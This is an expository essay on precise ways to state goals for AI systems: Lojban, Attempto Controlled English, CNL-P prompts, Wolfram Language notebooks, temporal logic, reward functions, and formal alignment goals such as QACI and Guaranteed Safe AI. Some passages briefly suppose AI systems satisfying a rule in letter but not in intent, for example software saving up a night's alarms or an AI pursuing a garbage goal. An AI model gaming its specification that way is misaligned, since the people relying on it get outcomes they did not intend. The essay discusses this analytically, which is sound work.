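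Ben Goertzel, a researcher working towards AI with broad, human-like abilities, presented Lojban++ in 2013 to reduce how much people would have to learn. It keeps Lojban's grammar and structure words but lets speakers use English content words. He meant it for communication between people and early versions of the AI he was working towards. Speakers don't have to learn Lojban's content words, which would be most of the work. But English words have several meanings, so for each one somebody has to decide which sense applies and what its numbered places are.

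Language models have since made the original problem much less pressing because they handle English well. They have been trained on very little Lojban. For *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 44,965 pairs of Lojban and English sentences, compared with almost 21 million for Esperanto. They measured translation with chrF++, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's sequences of letters and words match those in a reference translation. Before training on these data, the openly available model Qwen3.5-9B scored 9.0 translating into Lojban and 19.0 translating out of it. After training on about a million tokens (pieces of words), it scored 43.5 and 46.3.

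Models can evidently learn some Lojban from examples. But with the same amount of training, the model scored 56.5 when translating into Klingon and 68.3 into Quenya, one of Tolkien's Elvish languages. Its final score for translating into Lojban was the lowest among the eight invented languages in the experiment. Lojban's regular grammar doesn't seem to have made it especially easy for the model to write, although the test sentences differed between languages and may not have been equally hard.

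The score is also a poor measure of what Lojban is for. The third and fourth rows of the table above contain the same words and differ only in the position of *ke'e*, so a translation that confused them would lose few points, even though it would turn a school for pretty girls into a pretty school. A correct translation could also lose points for using a different but equivalent word order.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of the grammar more directly, with 48 questions that each paired a grammatical sentence with a scrambled version of it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for each answer, and two experienced Lojban users checked the arguments sentence by sentence. Both found fault with 1,102 of the 1,938 sentences, though many flaws were inevitable because half the arguments defended the wrong answer. Five newer models then tried to pick out the flawed sentences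 and explain the errors. All five did clearly worse than a human expert, who agreed with the established labels 92% of the time and correctly identified the error in 87% of the flawed sentences. Those models are now more than a year and a half old, so current ones may do better.

A conventional parser can answer all of the original 48 questions, and Recchia and colleagues used one to verify the grammatical sentences. But one of their two experts objected to 18 of the questions, saying that neither sentence was grammatical. The other expert preferred the official answers, but explained that the community disagrees about whether breaking certain rules makes a sentence ungrammatical. A parser gives definite answers in these cases only because its programmers chose which view to follow.

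Such questions are useful to researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems on subjects they don't know well. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also tested models on tasks related to Lojban in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, according to the Logical Language Group.

The small number of speakers is probably the biggest obstacle to using Lojban for instructions. *About Lojban* puts the number of fluent speakers in the dozens, after more than sixty years of work on the language and its predecessor. The Logical Language Group estimates that learning the 1,350 root words takes an hour a day for 8 to 12 weeks, and that fluency probably takes hundreds of hours. A hospital that wrote its rules in Lojban would have almost nobody to check them. Its managers would have to rely on a translation back into English, where the alarm sentence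 would again have two readings.

Relying on a language model instead is also risky, because a beginner would have no way of telling when its answer was wrong. *About Lojban* advises beginners not to learn from one, and reports that GPT-4o gave contradictory answers about whether a speaker can drop *cu* from *lo xasli cu barda*, "the donkey is big". The word is required, because *lo xasli barda* is a compound for some big thing connected with donkeys.

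### English with fixed rules

A controlled natural language avoids most of this learning because its sentences look like English. Its designers choose a subset of English with a fixed grammar and define how each sentence translates into logic. The best-known example is Attempto Controlled English, which Norbert Fuchs and colleagues at the University of Zurich have developed since the mid-1990s.

Take the sentence "Every alarm alerts a nurse." Attempto's parser treats "every alarm" as the start of a conditional: if something is an alarm, then what follows holds of it. "A nurse" introduces a second thing inside the "then" part, and "alerts" relates the two. Leaving out a variable that the parser adds for the event of alerting, the result is

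∀x (Alarm(x) → ∃y (Nurse(y) & Alerts(x, y)))

which has the any-nurse reading. To express the same-nurse reading, the writer has to put the nurse first, as in "There is a nurse that every alarm alerts." The rule is that whichever of "every" and "a" comes first in the sentence has the wider scope. It gives the original wording, "After every alarm, a nurse must be called", the any-nurse reading as well.

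Another rule attaches "with a monitor" to the verb in "The nurse examines a patient with a monitor", so the nurse is using the monitor. If the monitor belongs to the patient, the writer has to say "a patient that has a monitor". "And" groups before "or" unless a comma changes the order. The rules don't specify what content words such as "alarm" mean.

Attempto text can mislead people who don't know its rules, because it looks like ordinary English. In Attempto, "A nurse answers every alarm" means that one nurse answers all the alarms, because "a nurse" comes first. Most people on a ward would take it to mean that every alarm gets answered, though not necessarily by the same nurse. If they were shown a logical formula instead, they would at least know that they couldn't read it. Attempto's parser can print a paraphrase of its interpretation, which helps the writer catch such mistakes if she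 reads it carefully.

Tobias Kuhn, then at Zurich, tested how well people understood Attempto in experiments he described in *Controlled English for Knowledge Representation* (2010). He drew diagrams of small imaginary situations, showing people, objects and the relations between them, and asked whether each statement was true of the diagram. He chose diagrams over more questions in English because people can match words without grasping what a statement means.

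His main experiment had 64 participants with no training in computer science or logic. Each worked with both Attempto and a simplified version of a notation that engineers use for the same kind of logic, in which "every nurse answers an alarm" would look something like "nurse SubTypeOf answers some alarm". Participants judged roughly nine in ten of the Attempto statements correctly and somewhat fewer of those in the other notation. Guessing would have got half right. They were also faster with Attempto.

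This is good evidence that people can read controlled English with very little training. But the advantage in accuracy was modest, and the comparison notation was made of English words, so the result doesn't show how Attempto would compare with notation that uses ∀ and ∃. An average over short statements can also hide the few that people would ordinarily interpret differently from the way Attempto's rules do, and those statements are the most likely to mislead. Kuhn's participants also had a picture of the situation, whereas a manager checking a rule has only her own idea of what she wanted, and may not have thought about which nurse it was.

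### Controlled language for prompts

*When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to instructions for language models. Its language, CNL-P, divides a prompt into labelled blocks for the model's role, constraints, data types, variables and the steps it should follow. The grammar specifies which blocks a prompt may contain and how they fit together. Before anyone runs a prompt, a separate program checks that it follows these rules.

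CNL-P controls the layout of a prompt more than its language, because a description inside the blocks can be any string of words. A hospital could paste "After every alarm, a nurse must be called" into the constraints, and the sentence would still have both of its readings. CNL-P also has no defined translation into logic, so it isn't a controlled natural language in the sense that Attempto is.

Xing and colleagues tested five models on 50 examples from each of six classification tasks with known answers, using plain prompts, CNL-P and two looser templates. The models were about as accurate with CNL-P as with plain prompts. They could follow the new format without having it explained, but these tests give little support to the paper's broader claim that CNL-P improves their responses.

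The checking program did better. It found every deliberate mistake in 47 prompts, while GPT-4o got 76.6% right and reported some errors that weren't there. GPT-4o repeatedly missed that one prompt passed the region "JP" to a service that accepted only the US, Canada, Australia, the UK and India. The comparison favours the checker, because the researchers built the test around kinds of error that CNL-P's syntax makes detectable, but an ordinary program that reliably catches such errors is still useful.

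Kuhn has also proposed rating controlled languages from 1 to 5 on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. Xing and colleagues give CNL-P a 3 for precision and a 4 for naturalness, which means that native speakers need no training to understand its sentences. Their own evaluation casts some doubt on the 4. Four people with programming experience strongly preferred CNL-P to the two templates, but two from education and business rated its readability lower and needed extra time to understand its types and variables. Two people are far too few to establish whether the 4 is right, but they are more typical than the programmers of the users who would most need a language like English.

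## Computational languages and notebooks

Attempto fixes how a sentence parses but leaves words such as "alarm" and "nurse" undefined. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist whose company makes the mathematics program Mathematica, wants to fix the meanings of many words as well. *How Should We Talk to AIs?* (Wolfram, 2015) proposed that people give AI systems complex goals in the program's own language, now named the Wolfram Language. Wolfram thought English was good enough for short phrases like "moons of pluto" and for simple goals when the machine already knew its user's life well. He expected longer instructions in English to become as convoluted as legal documents.

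Like Dijkstra, Wolfram takes mathematical notation as his model, but he wants to extend it far beyond mathematics into what he calls a computational language. In his usage, a programming language can directly describe only things inside a computer, such as numbers and lists, while a computational language can also refer to planets, cities and chocolate chip cookies.

### From a phrase to a computation

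Everything in the Wolfram Language is a symbolic expression, usually a name followed by square brackets that contain further expressions. `Plus[2, 3]` is one, and it evaluates to 5. A name doesn't need a value, so an expression can simply stand for something in the world. `Entity["Planet", "Jupiter"]` stands for the planet, and functions can compute with whatever the company's database contains about it. An example from Wolfram's *What We've Built Is a Computational Language (and That's Very Important!)* (2019) divides the mass of Jupiter by the mass of the Earth, which gives about 318:

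```
Entity["Planet", "Jupiter"]["Mass"]/Entity["Planet", "Earth"]["Mass"]
```

The essay also gives the request "5 largest cities in the world by population" and its translation:

```
EntityClass["City",
  {EntityProperty["City", "Population"] -> TakeLargest[5]}] // EntityList
```

`EntityProperty["City", "Population"]` identifies one property in the database. The arrow attaches a condition to that property, so `EntityClass` selects the cities with the five largest values. `// EntityList` then turns that selection into a list.

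The code specifies which database property determines the ranking and what kind of thing the answer contains. It has no counterpart to "in the world", so a reader has to know that a search with no restriction covers every city in the database. It also doesn't show what counts as a city, which the people who built the database decided. The Chinese municipality of Chongqing has about 32 million people in an area roughly the size of Austria, so its place on the list depends on whether "city" means the municipality or the built-up area at its centre.

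Users can also type an entity's name in English and let the program look it up. In Wolfram's examples, the program interpreted "nyc" as New York City and "ny" as New York State, with the city as an alternative that the user could select. Once the user has chosen, the code contains a unique internal name, so the program doesn't have to interpret the English name again in later steps. The user can see this lexical ambiguity being resolved.

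### Who decides what an entity means

In the Wolfram Language, "New York City" means the legal entity, with its legal borders. *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (Wolfram, 2016) uses this as an example of a precise meaning. The definition suits a question about city taxes, but someone studying commuting might want the suburbs too, and she couldn't tell from the name that they were missing.

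The company's designers make these decisions. *The Practical Business of Ontology* (Wolfram, 2017) describes a meeting about whether a chemical was "like a city or like a number". For the verb "eat", Wolfram suggested a standard meaning along the lines of "ingestion of food by a person (or animal)", which would exclude uses like "this function eats its arguments". He claims only to give a word some meaning that a machine can compute with, not to capture its true meaning.

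One advantage of having one company decide is that every user's code refers to the same New York City. But if the company revises its data, the same five-city query may return a different list. People who put contracts into code face the same choices. Genesereth (2021), in *Contract Definition Language*, writes that working out which objects and relations a contract needs is often the most difficult step and often gets the least attention. The hospital would have to do this work itself, because its nurses and alarms aren't in anyone's database.

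### A language for contracts and constitutions

Wolfram's 2016 essay proposed a much larger extension, which he called a symbolic discourse language. His example was "you should eat a banana". The Wolfram Language could represent the banana but had no meaningful way to represent "you", "should" or "eat". He planned to treat verbs as functions, with arguments for who acts and what they act on, and "you" as a variable that stands for a particular person. He accepted that the language would lose tone, so that "2+2" and "hey, will you work out 2+2 for me" would become the same expression.

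Wolfram wanted the language mainly for contracts. Many clauses already have the form "if X happens, then Y must follow", and banks run some financial contracts as small programs. If whole contracts were written in code, lawyers could simulate a contract under thousands of events, or ask whether two contracts had the same consequences. Wolfram concedes that no procedure can answer every such question, but he expects most of the ones people ask to be manageable.

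A contract written in code also needs data about what happened. A GPS trace can establish where a lorry went, but not whether its fruit was good enough to be "Fancy Grade". For such cases, Wolfram suggests that the parties agree to accept the classification of a neural network trained on examples. This would give the vague term a sharp boundary, but the boundary would be set by millions of numerical weights, and he acknowledges that nobody could expect to understand that part of the contract by reading it.

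In the essay, Wolfram also proposes using the discourse language to instruct AI systems. Someone who sends an AI to fetch cookies from a shop doesn't want it to steal them, but can't list every such condition in advance. Wolfram would supply the missing conditions through a "constitution" for AIs, a set of laws and a code of conduct written in this language. He doubts that a few simple principles would be enough, and expects unintended consequences whatever the rules are.

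He also recognises that the language wouldn't settle what the constitution should require. Someone writing a rule to maximise happiness, for instance, has to specify whether to maximise the average or the median. Suppose three people could each have a happiness of 5, or one could have 1 and the other two 6 each. The first arrangement has the higher average, 5 against 4.3, and the second has the higher median, 6 against 5. Both rules are easy to write precisely, and a programmer could choose either without realising that anyone might object.

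Little of this language seems to be publicly available. The software company Monax (2018) announced a plan with Wolfram Blockchain Labs to build infrastructure for computable contracts. In 2019 Wolfram wrote that his language couldn't yet cover everything in every contract, and in 2024 he wrote that he had finally launched a serious project to build the discourse language. No title in Wolfram's *Artificial Intelligence* index, which lists his essays on the subject up to September 2026, announces a finished version.

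Other people's contract languages had also made limited progress by 2021. Smart contracts, programs that carry out their own terms, moved enormous sums in cryptocurrency. But according to Stanford Law School's *Could Document Assembly and Analytics offer a Beachhead for Computational Law* (2021), they had mostly not replaced ordinary leases, sales agreements or employment contracts.

### Reading code that a machine wrote

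Language models changed the proposal, because a user can now ask in English and have a model write the code. Wolfram (2026) argues in *Launching Version 15 of Wolfram Language & Mathematica* that the code shows precisely what the AI understood, so the user can check whether it is what she wants and, if not, edit it or ask for a change.

The first half of this is largely right. Unlike an English paraphrase, the code, together with the built-in definitions, determines what the machine will compute. The second half assumes that she can read the code. Wolfram's designers took function names from English to make the code easier to understand, and most people could guess roughly what the five-city query does. But the English names create the same weakness as in Attempto, because a reader who relies on them will give `City` its everyday meaning and may never ask how the database defines it.

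When Wolfram (2024) introduced an earlier version of the assistant in *Useful to the Point of Being Revolutionary*, he promised that people could get started without knowing anything about computational language. People without that knowledge benefit most from having a machine write the code, but they are also the least able to check it.

Wolfram supports his claim with demonstrations. In one, he described what he wanted sloppily and got a reasonable result that wasn't what he had in mind. He reworded the request, got something closer but still wrong, and fixed it by asking for one more change. This shows that the loop can work for Wolfram, who designed the language and would be unusually good at spotting a mistake.

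Other users have reported mixed results on the company's forum. An experienced user who replied to Abbott's post *Empowering mathematics education through programming with Wolfram AI and chat-enabled notebooks* often found the assistant useful, but wrote that helping it along, even successfully, usually took longer than doing the work without it. The post *V15 AI Assistant* describes giving the 2026 version the same request, about the vibrations of a five-sided drum, in several fresh sessions. The answers varied, and one contained code that failed because of a syntax error, which is fairly harmless because the user can see that something went wrong. These anecdotes don't show how often people accept code that runs but computes the wrong thing.

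### What a notebook adds

A notebook is a document made of cells that contain prose, code, or the results of running that code. Readers can therefore check code by looking at its results as well as by reading it. Wolfram's company introduced notebooks with the first version of Mathematica in 1988, and many researchers now use Jupyter, an open-source notebook system.

Someone who can't follow the five-city query can run it and check whether Chongqing is in the result. She can also change the 5 to 20, or ask for each city's population. In a longer calculation, she can run one step at a time to find where the numbers stop making sense. This form of validation works well for people who know what a correct answer should look like. It helps less when a wrong answer looks plausible, as "the minimum level" did to the pump engineers.

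In 2023 the company added chat cells, which send text to a language model instead of running it as code. Wolfram explains in *A New Kind of Notebook* that the model receives the contents of the cells above, so it can refer to earlier prose, code and results. The same question can get a different answer each time. A user who wants a record of what she did has to keep the code, because the English request may not produce it again.

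*From Computational to Conversational Notebooks* (2024) also presents chat as a natural addition to notebooks. It argues that code-completion models mostly help the user write more code, while a chat resembles working with a colleague. By June 2026, Wolfram Research had put an assistant in every new Wolfram notebook. Wolfram also describes tools that let outside coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, run Wolfram Language code and read and write notebooks. A person may therefore open a notebook in which a machine wrote both the prose and the code, and the notebook has no built-in check that the two agree.

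### Hidden state

The results in a notebook can also fail to match its code. When someone runs a cell, the program stores any values the cell sets, and any cell run later uses those values, wherever it is on the page. In Wolfram's example, one cell sets x to 5, and a cell higher up that evaluates x will return 5 if it is run afterwards. Rickard's *Literate Programming with LLMs* lists the same problem among the drawbacks of Jupyter, where users can run cells in any order. Programmers call the stored values hidden state because the page may not show them.

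Suppose the hospital wants to know how many nurse calls came too late, and the delays after four alarms were 20, 45, 70 and 130 seconds. An analyst runs the first cell below, which sets the limit to 60 seconds, and then the second, which counts the delays above that limit and returns 2. To try a looser limit, she adds a third cell that sets it to 120, runs it, and then runs the second cell again.

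| Place on the page | Code | Last run | Displayed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | `limit = 60` | 1st | 60 |
| Second | `Count[{20, 45, 70, 130}, d_ /; d > limit]` | 4th | 1 |
| Third | `limit = 120` | 3rd | 120 |

The symbol `/;` means "such that". Anyone who reads down the page sees a limit of 60 seconds and then a count of 1, although two of the delays are longer than 60 seconds. Notebooks usually number cells in the order they ran, so a careful reader could work out what happened. If the analyst deletes the third cell, the only clue left is a gap in the numbering. Running the second cell again still returns 1, because the program still has 120 in memory.

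A language model can be misled in the same way. In the 2023 design, a chat cell placed between the second and third cells would send the model the limit of 60 and the count of 1, but not the 120 that explains the count. An agent that can run code could check the current value of `limit` if it works in the same session and something prompts it to do so.

Many published notebooks don't seem to reproduce their own results when rerun. For *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to run 863,878 of them. About 24% ran without an error, and only 4% gave the same results as before.

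*Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2024) covers 27,271 notebooks. Of these, 15,817 were in Python and listed the software they needed in a standard way. The researchers were able to install that software for 10,388 notebooks, which they then ran. Of those 10,388, 1,203 ran without errors and 879 (about 8.5%) gave identical results.

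Hidden state explains only some of these failures. More than 5,000 of the biomedical notebooks couldn't be run at all because the software they needed wouldn't install. Others may have depended on a missing file, and a calculation that uses random numbers can give a slightly different result even when nothing is wrong. The figures show that readers often can't get the main benefit of a notebook, being able to run it, but they don't show that most of the original results were wrong.

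The usual remedy for hidden state is to start a new session and run every cell from top to bottom. Some newer systems, such as Pluto and marimo, rerun dependent cells automatically and don't let two cells set the same variable. An AI agent could also do a fresh run before handing over a notebook. In the example, this would change the count back to 2, the correct count for the limit shown in the notebook. But if the hospital had wanted a limit of 40 seconds, the correct count would be 3, and a fresh run would still give 2.

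## Goals written as formulas

The hospital's notebook can count late calls only after they happen. Software that has to prevent them needs a rule about what should happen during the night, written in a form it can check its plans against, such as a temporal logic formula. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) calls linear temporal logic the de facto standard for specifying systems that keep responding to events.

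### Rules about a sequence of events

Linear temporal logic describes traces, which are lists of steps with the facts that hold at each one. For the hospital, the basic facts could be *alarm* (an alarm sounds at this step) and *call* (the software calls a nurse at this step). Formulas combine these facts using "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and four operators for time.

| Operator | True at a given step if |
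|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at the following step |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true at that step or a later one |
| G p ("always") | p is true at that step and at every later one |
| p U q ("until") | q is true at that step or a later one, and p is true at every step before then |

The order of the operators matters, as it did with ∀ and ∃. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, express the task of balancing a pendulum as F G *up*, which means that from some moment on the pendulum stays upright. The reverse order, G F *up*, is also true of a pendulum that keeps falling over, as long as it always gets back up.

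The English sentence "The light flashes until a nurse arrives" doesn't make clear whether a nurse has to arrive at all. The operator U is stricter than "until" here, because *flash* U *arrive* is false if no nurse ever arrives. A weaker operator, W, covers the reading in which no nurse has to arrive. But *flash* U *arrive* allows the light to go on flashing after the nurse arrives, which most English speakers would take the sentence to exclude.

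The rule "always, if there is an alarm, then eventually a call" becomes G(*alarm* → F *call*). Here are two short traces to test it on.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | alarm | – | call | – |
| Trace B | alarm | call | alarm | – |

In trace A, the only alarm sounds at step 0 and a call follows at step 2, so F *call* is true at step 0. The conditional is true at the other steps because they have no alarm, so trace A satisfies the rule. In trace B, a call at step 1 follows the alarm at step 0, but no call follows the alarm at step 2, so trace B breaks the rule.

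That verdict assumes that the trace ends at step 3. Logicians traditionally interpret the formulas over infinite traces, so trace B would be only the beginning of a trace, and a call might still come at any later step. No finite log could show that the software had broken the rule, or that it would always obey it. A single call also satisfies the rule for every alarm before it, so the software that saves up a night's alarms still passes.

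Linear temporal logic has no symbols for "every nurse" or "some nurse", but with a short staff list the writer can name them all. If Anna and Ben are the only nurses, the two readings of the alarm sentence become:

Any nurse: G(*alarm* → F(*callAnna* ∨ *callBen*))

Same nurse: G(*alarm* → F *callAnna*) ∨ G(*alarm* → F *callBen*)

People don't have to write the formulas themselves. Neider and Roy survey programs that infer a formula from examples of good and bad behaviour, usually by looking for the smallest one that fits them all. If the hospital offered trace A as good and trace B as bad, one of the smallest would be "not X *call*", which means that no call happens at step 1. This would be useless as a rule for the ward. From good examples alone, the smallest formula is "true", which every trace satisfies. The programs need more examples than this, or some further requirement, to produce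 a formula close to what the hospital intended.

### Time limits and margins

Signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities such as distance or speed. G(*alarm* → F[0,60] *call*) requires a call within 60 seconds after every alarm. In the notebook example, the delays of 70 and 130 seconds break this rule. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can check such formulas. It quotes one from earlier research that contains G[470,491](z < 1.69), which means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

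When a formula uses measured quantities, we can also calculate the margin by which a trace satisfies it. Suppose a delivery robot must always stay at least 2 metres from patients, and its distance readings are 5, 3 and 2.4 metres. The readings exceed the limit by 3, 1 and 0.4 metres. The margin for an "always" formula is the smallest of these, 0.4 metres. If the last reading had been 1.7 metres, the margin would have been −0.3 metres, and a negative margin means the trace breaks the rule.

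The other operators have similar rules. "Eventually" takes the largest value, because one success is enough. For "at some point the distance is at least 4 metres", the same readings give 1, −1 and −1.6, so the margin is 1. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign.

A margin of 0.4 means that every reading could be wrong by up to 0.4 metres and the robot would still have obeyed the rule at those moments. It doesn't show how close the robot came between readings. The margin depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that stayed 2.4 metres away throughout would get the same score. Because it measures distance rather than time, a call after 5 seconds satisfies the 60-second rule as well as a call after 59. When a formula combines several quantities, taking the smaller margin may mean comparing metres with metres per second, and the result can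 change with the units.

### Directing an agent

A planner can use its model of the environment to predict the trace each plan would produce, discard the plans that break the formula, and choose the remaining plan that satisfies it by the largest margin.

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts without such a model. It tries actions, observes what happens and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Designers usually direct it with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. The agent tries to maximise the total, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

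With a temporal-logic objective, the agent instead tries to maximise the probability that its trace satisfies the formula. The designer also has to supply a labelling function, which specifies which propositions, such as *alarm*, are true in each state.

The agent also needs memory, because the right action may depend on what has already happened. For the alarm rule, a tracker with two settings is enough. An alarm without a call switches it to "owed", and a call switches it to "clear". An infinite trace satisfies the rule exactly when the tracker is at "clear" infinitely often. Programs can build such trackers from formulas, and researchers also use the trackers to generate rewards.

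A designer who writes a goal as a formula doesn't have to invent numbers. A reward function for a household robot needs a penalty for a scuffed wall and another for a dropped fork, and Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, cite the difficulty of choosing them. But a plain formula is either satisfied or violated. If it requires the robot to answer every alarm and the robot has already missed one for good, the formula gives it no reason to answer the next thousand, while a penalty for each missed alarm would. Rewards are better at expressing compromises, provided the designer can choose the numbers.

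### Tasks that no reward can capture

Many researchers in reinforcement learning assume that a reward function can express any goal, an idea called the reward hypothesis. Abel and colleagues proved that this is false for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They assumed a finite environment, policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and a fixed discount for later rewards. They judged policies by their expected total reward from the starting state.

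One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. A smaller example, similar to another of theirs, shows why. Suppose a robot visits ward A and ward B in turn and plays a low or a high tone in each. The hospital wants the tones to differ so that staff can tell which ward the robot is in, but either ward can have the low tone.

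| Tone in ward A | Tone in ward B | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| low | high | yes |
| high | low | yes |
| low | low | no |
| high | high | no |

The designer has four rewards to choose, one for each tone in each ward. The two acceptable policies together use each reward once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs earn the same total. If the acceptable policies earn 10 each per round, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them. Either they earn 10 each, and the agent has no reason to avoid them, or one earns more than 10 and the agent will prefer it.

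Temporal logic can express the task: (G(*A* → *low*) & G(*B* → *high*)) ∨ (G(*A* → *high*) & G(*B* → *low*)). A single reward can express it too, if the designer adds the previous tone to the state and rewards the robot for changing tones. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) therefore describes the theorem as a limit on rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. The designer can also use several rewards at once, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that together they can characterise any set of these policies. Here, one reward could count low tones and another high tones, and the hospital could require both totals to be above zero.

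Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by generating 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and failures were generally more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. People don't choose tasks at random, so these results don't show how often a real designer would have a task that Markov rewards can't express.

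Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that designers can use in advance to find a suitable reward function for a task in a given environment, or to learn that none exists. But the algorithm requires an exact description of the environment, and a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

### Rules that an agent can't be sure of learning

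Temporal logic can express the tone task, but Yang and colleagues proved that no agent can be guaranteed to learn most temporal-logic objectives. Such a guarantee would mean that in any finite environment, after a limited number of trials, the agent would with high probability have a policy almost as likely to satisfy the formula as the best one. This guarantee is possible only for formulas that can always be judged true or false after a fixed number of steps, such as "an alarm sounds now and at the next step". It is therefore impossible for F *goal*, G *safe* and the alarm rule.

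The argument uses two environments that look identical at first. For illustration, an agent stands in a room with two buttons. Each press of one button has a small probability p of opening a door to the goal, and each press of the other has the same probability of opening a door to a dead end. The agent doesn't know which button is which, and it learns nothing from pressing them until a door opens, so until then it can only guess.

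If the agent may fail at most 10% of the time, it needs at least log(0.2)/log(1 − p) trials. This comes to 1,609 trials when p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough for every p.

Discounted rewards avoid this problem by giving the distant future very little weight. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.99, and p is one in a million. Always pressing the right button then has an expected discounted reward of only about 0.0001, so an agent that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing by this measure. Under F *goal*, however, the right button succeeds with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0.

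A time limit doesn't always help. "Every alarm gets a call within 60 seconds" still covers an unlimited number of future alarms. The same rule restricted to one eight-hour shift qualifies, because the shift has a fixed number of steps. Another solution is to assume a minimum value for p, if someone knows enough about the environment to justify one. Some algorithms instead report how far their policy might be from the best one, though they may only be able to report that it could be as bad as possible.

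The theorem is about guarantees that hold even in the worst environment, so it doesn't imply that learning agents usually fail. When Yang and colleagues tested several existing algorithms, the agents learned, but they needed far more trials as p became smaller. A hospital still can't rule out a rare event just because an agent did well in training and the event never came up there.

### A goal defined by human reflection

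The rules so far each cover one task, but some alignment researchers have tried to formally define everything a powerful AI should aim for. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposed what Christiano believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. He didn't consider it an adequate solution.

"Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying how to arrive at values instead of listing them. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts this in one line, defining the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good "I" would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. In Christiano's formal version, "I" is a mathematical model of a human brain, and the reflection takes place in a simulated environment where that person has powerful resources and a very long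 time to think. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the person eventually settles on.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the idea, compares this to defining a number as "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)". The definition specifies exactly one number, although nobody can calculate it. An AI would likewise have to estimate what the simulated person would conclude.

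The post's main objection is that technical decisions about the simulation are also ethical ones. A modeller might leave out hunger because hungry people think less clearly and are less generous. But the experience of hunger may also be part of why people care about suffering. The choice of whom to simulate, and for how long, could similarly affect the result. Even a small error in the final utility function could matter a great deal once a powerful AI maximized that function.

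The details of the simulation wouldn't matter if anyone who reflected for long enough would arrive at the same values, a possibility discussed in the post, but there is little evidence for that, and philosophers still disagree about ethics after centuries of thought. Christiano's claim is more modest, since a goal can avoid being obviously terrible without being right. According to Arbital, defining U isn't enough, because the AI also needs a definition of what would happen if it took a given action, and philosophers disagree about that too.

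### Questions and answers on a computer

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, defines a goal without requiring a model of a brain. A person receives a question as a computer file and later saves an answer as another file. The goal depends on what the answer file would have contained if the question file had been different. If the different question asked what the AI should value, the hypothetical answer could guide the AI's choices.

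In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson write the QACI goal in set theory. A central part of the mathematics, which *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes, is a function that splits a possible world into a piece of data and everything else. The function also provides a way to find the corresponding data in other worlds and replace that data with different data.

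In the real world, the formula therefore refers to two files and, through them, to the person who connects them. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, named after the organisation where Leake and Persson did this work, explains why this should be easier than referring to a physical substance. An AI built to maximise diamonds would need a definition of "diamond" that still worked however its understanding of physics changed, whereas a string of bits is easier to specify. The drawback is that the AI's goal depends on the person who writes the answers, so if that person wanted only diamonds, the AI would maximise diamonds.

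The files are hard to find. Suppose a world is the string 0010110 and the question is 1011. The rule "take the third to sixth digits" finds it. In another world, 1100101, the same rule returns 0010, which probably has nothing to do with any question. The sketch of QACI concedes that its method would return "garbage" in the immense majority of cases, but expresses the hope that a consistent rule would work often enough for the real answers to outweigh the noise. That might be true, but the sketch does not prove it, and an AI that pursued the noise would be following its formula correctly.

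### Proofs about a model of the world

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a less ambitious use of formal goals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The specification only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes, not cover everything people value. Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), to develop the approach.

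The hospital's specification could be "with a probability of at least 99%, every alarm tonight gets a call within 60 seconds". Suppose that in the world model, each alarm has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a late call, and there are at most 100 alarms a night. The chance of any late call is then at most 100 × 1/10,000, or 1%, and the verifier can prove that the software meets the specification. If the telephone network actually fails on 1 in 1,000 calls, the true risk could be nearly 10%, even though the proof contains no mistake.

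The central objection in Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that proofs are about symbols, and apply to the physical world only as far as the model matches it. Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most, such as an engineered virus, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model accurately enough, with starting conditions that nobody could measure in enough detail. He also doubts that more capable AI will remove these obstacles soon.

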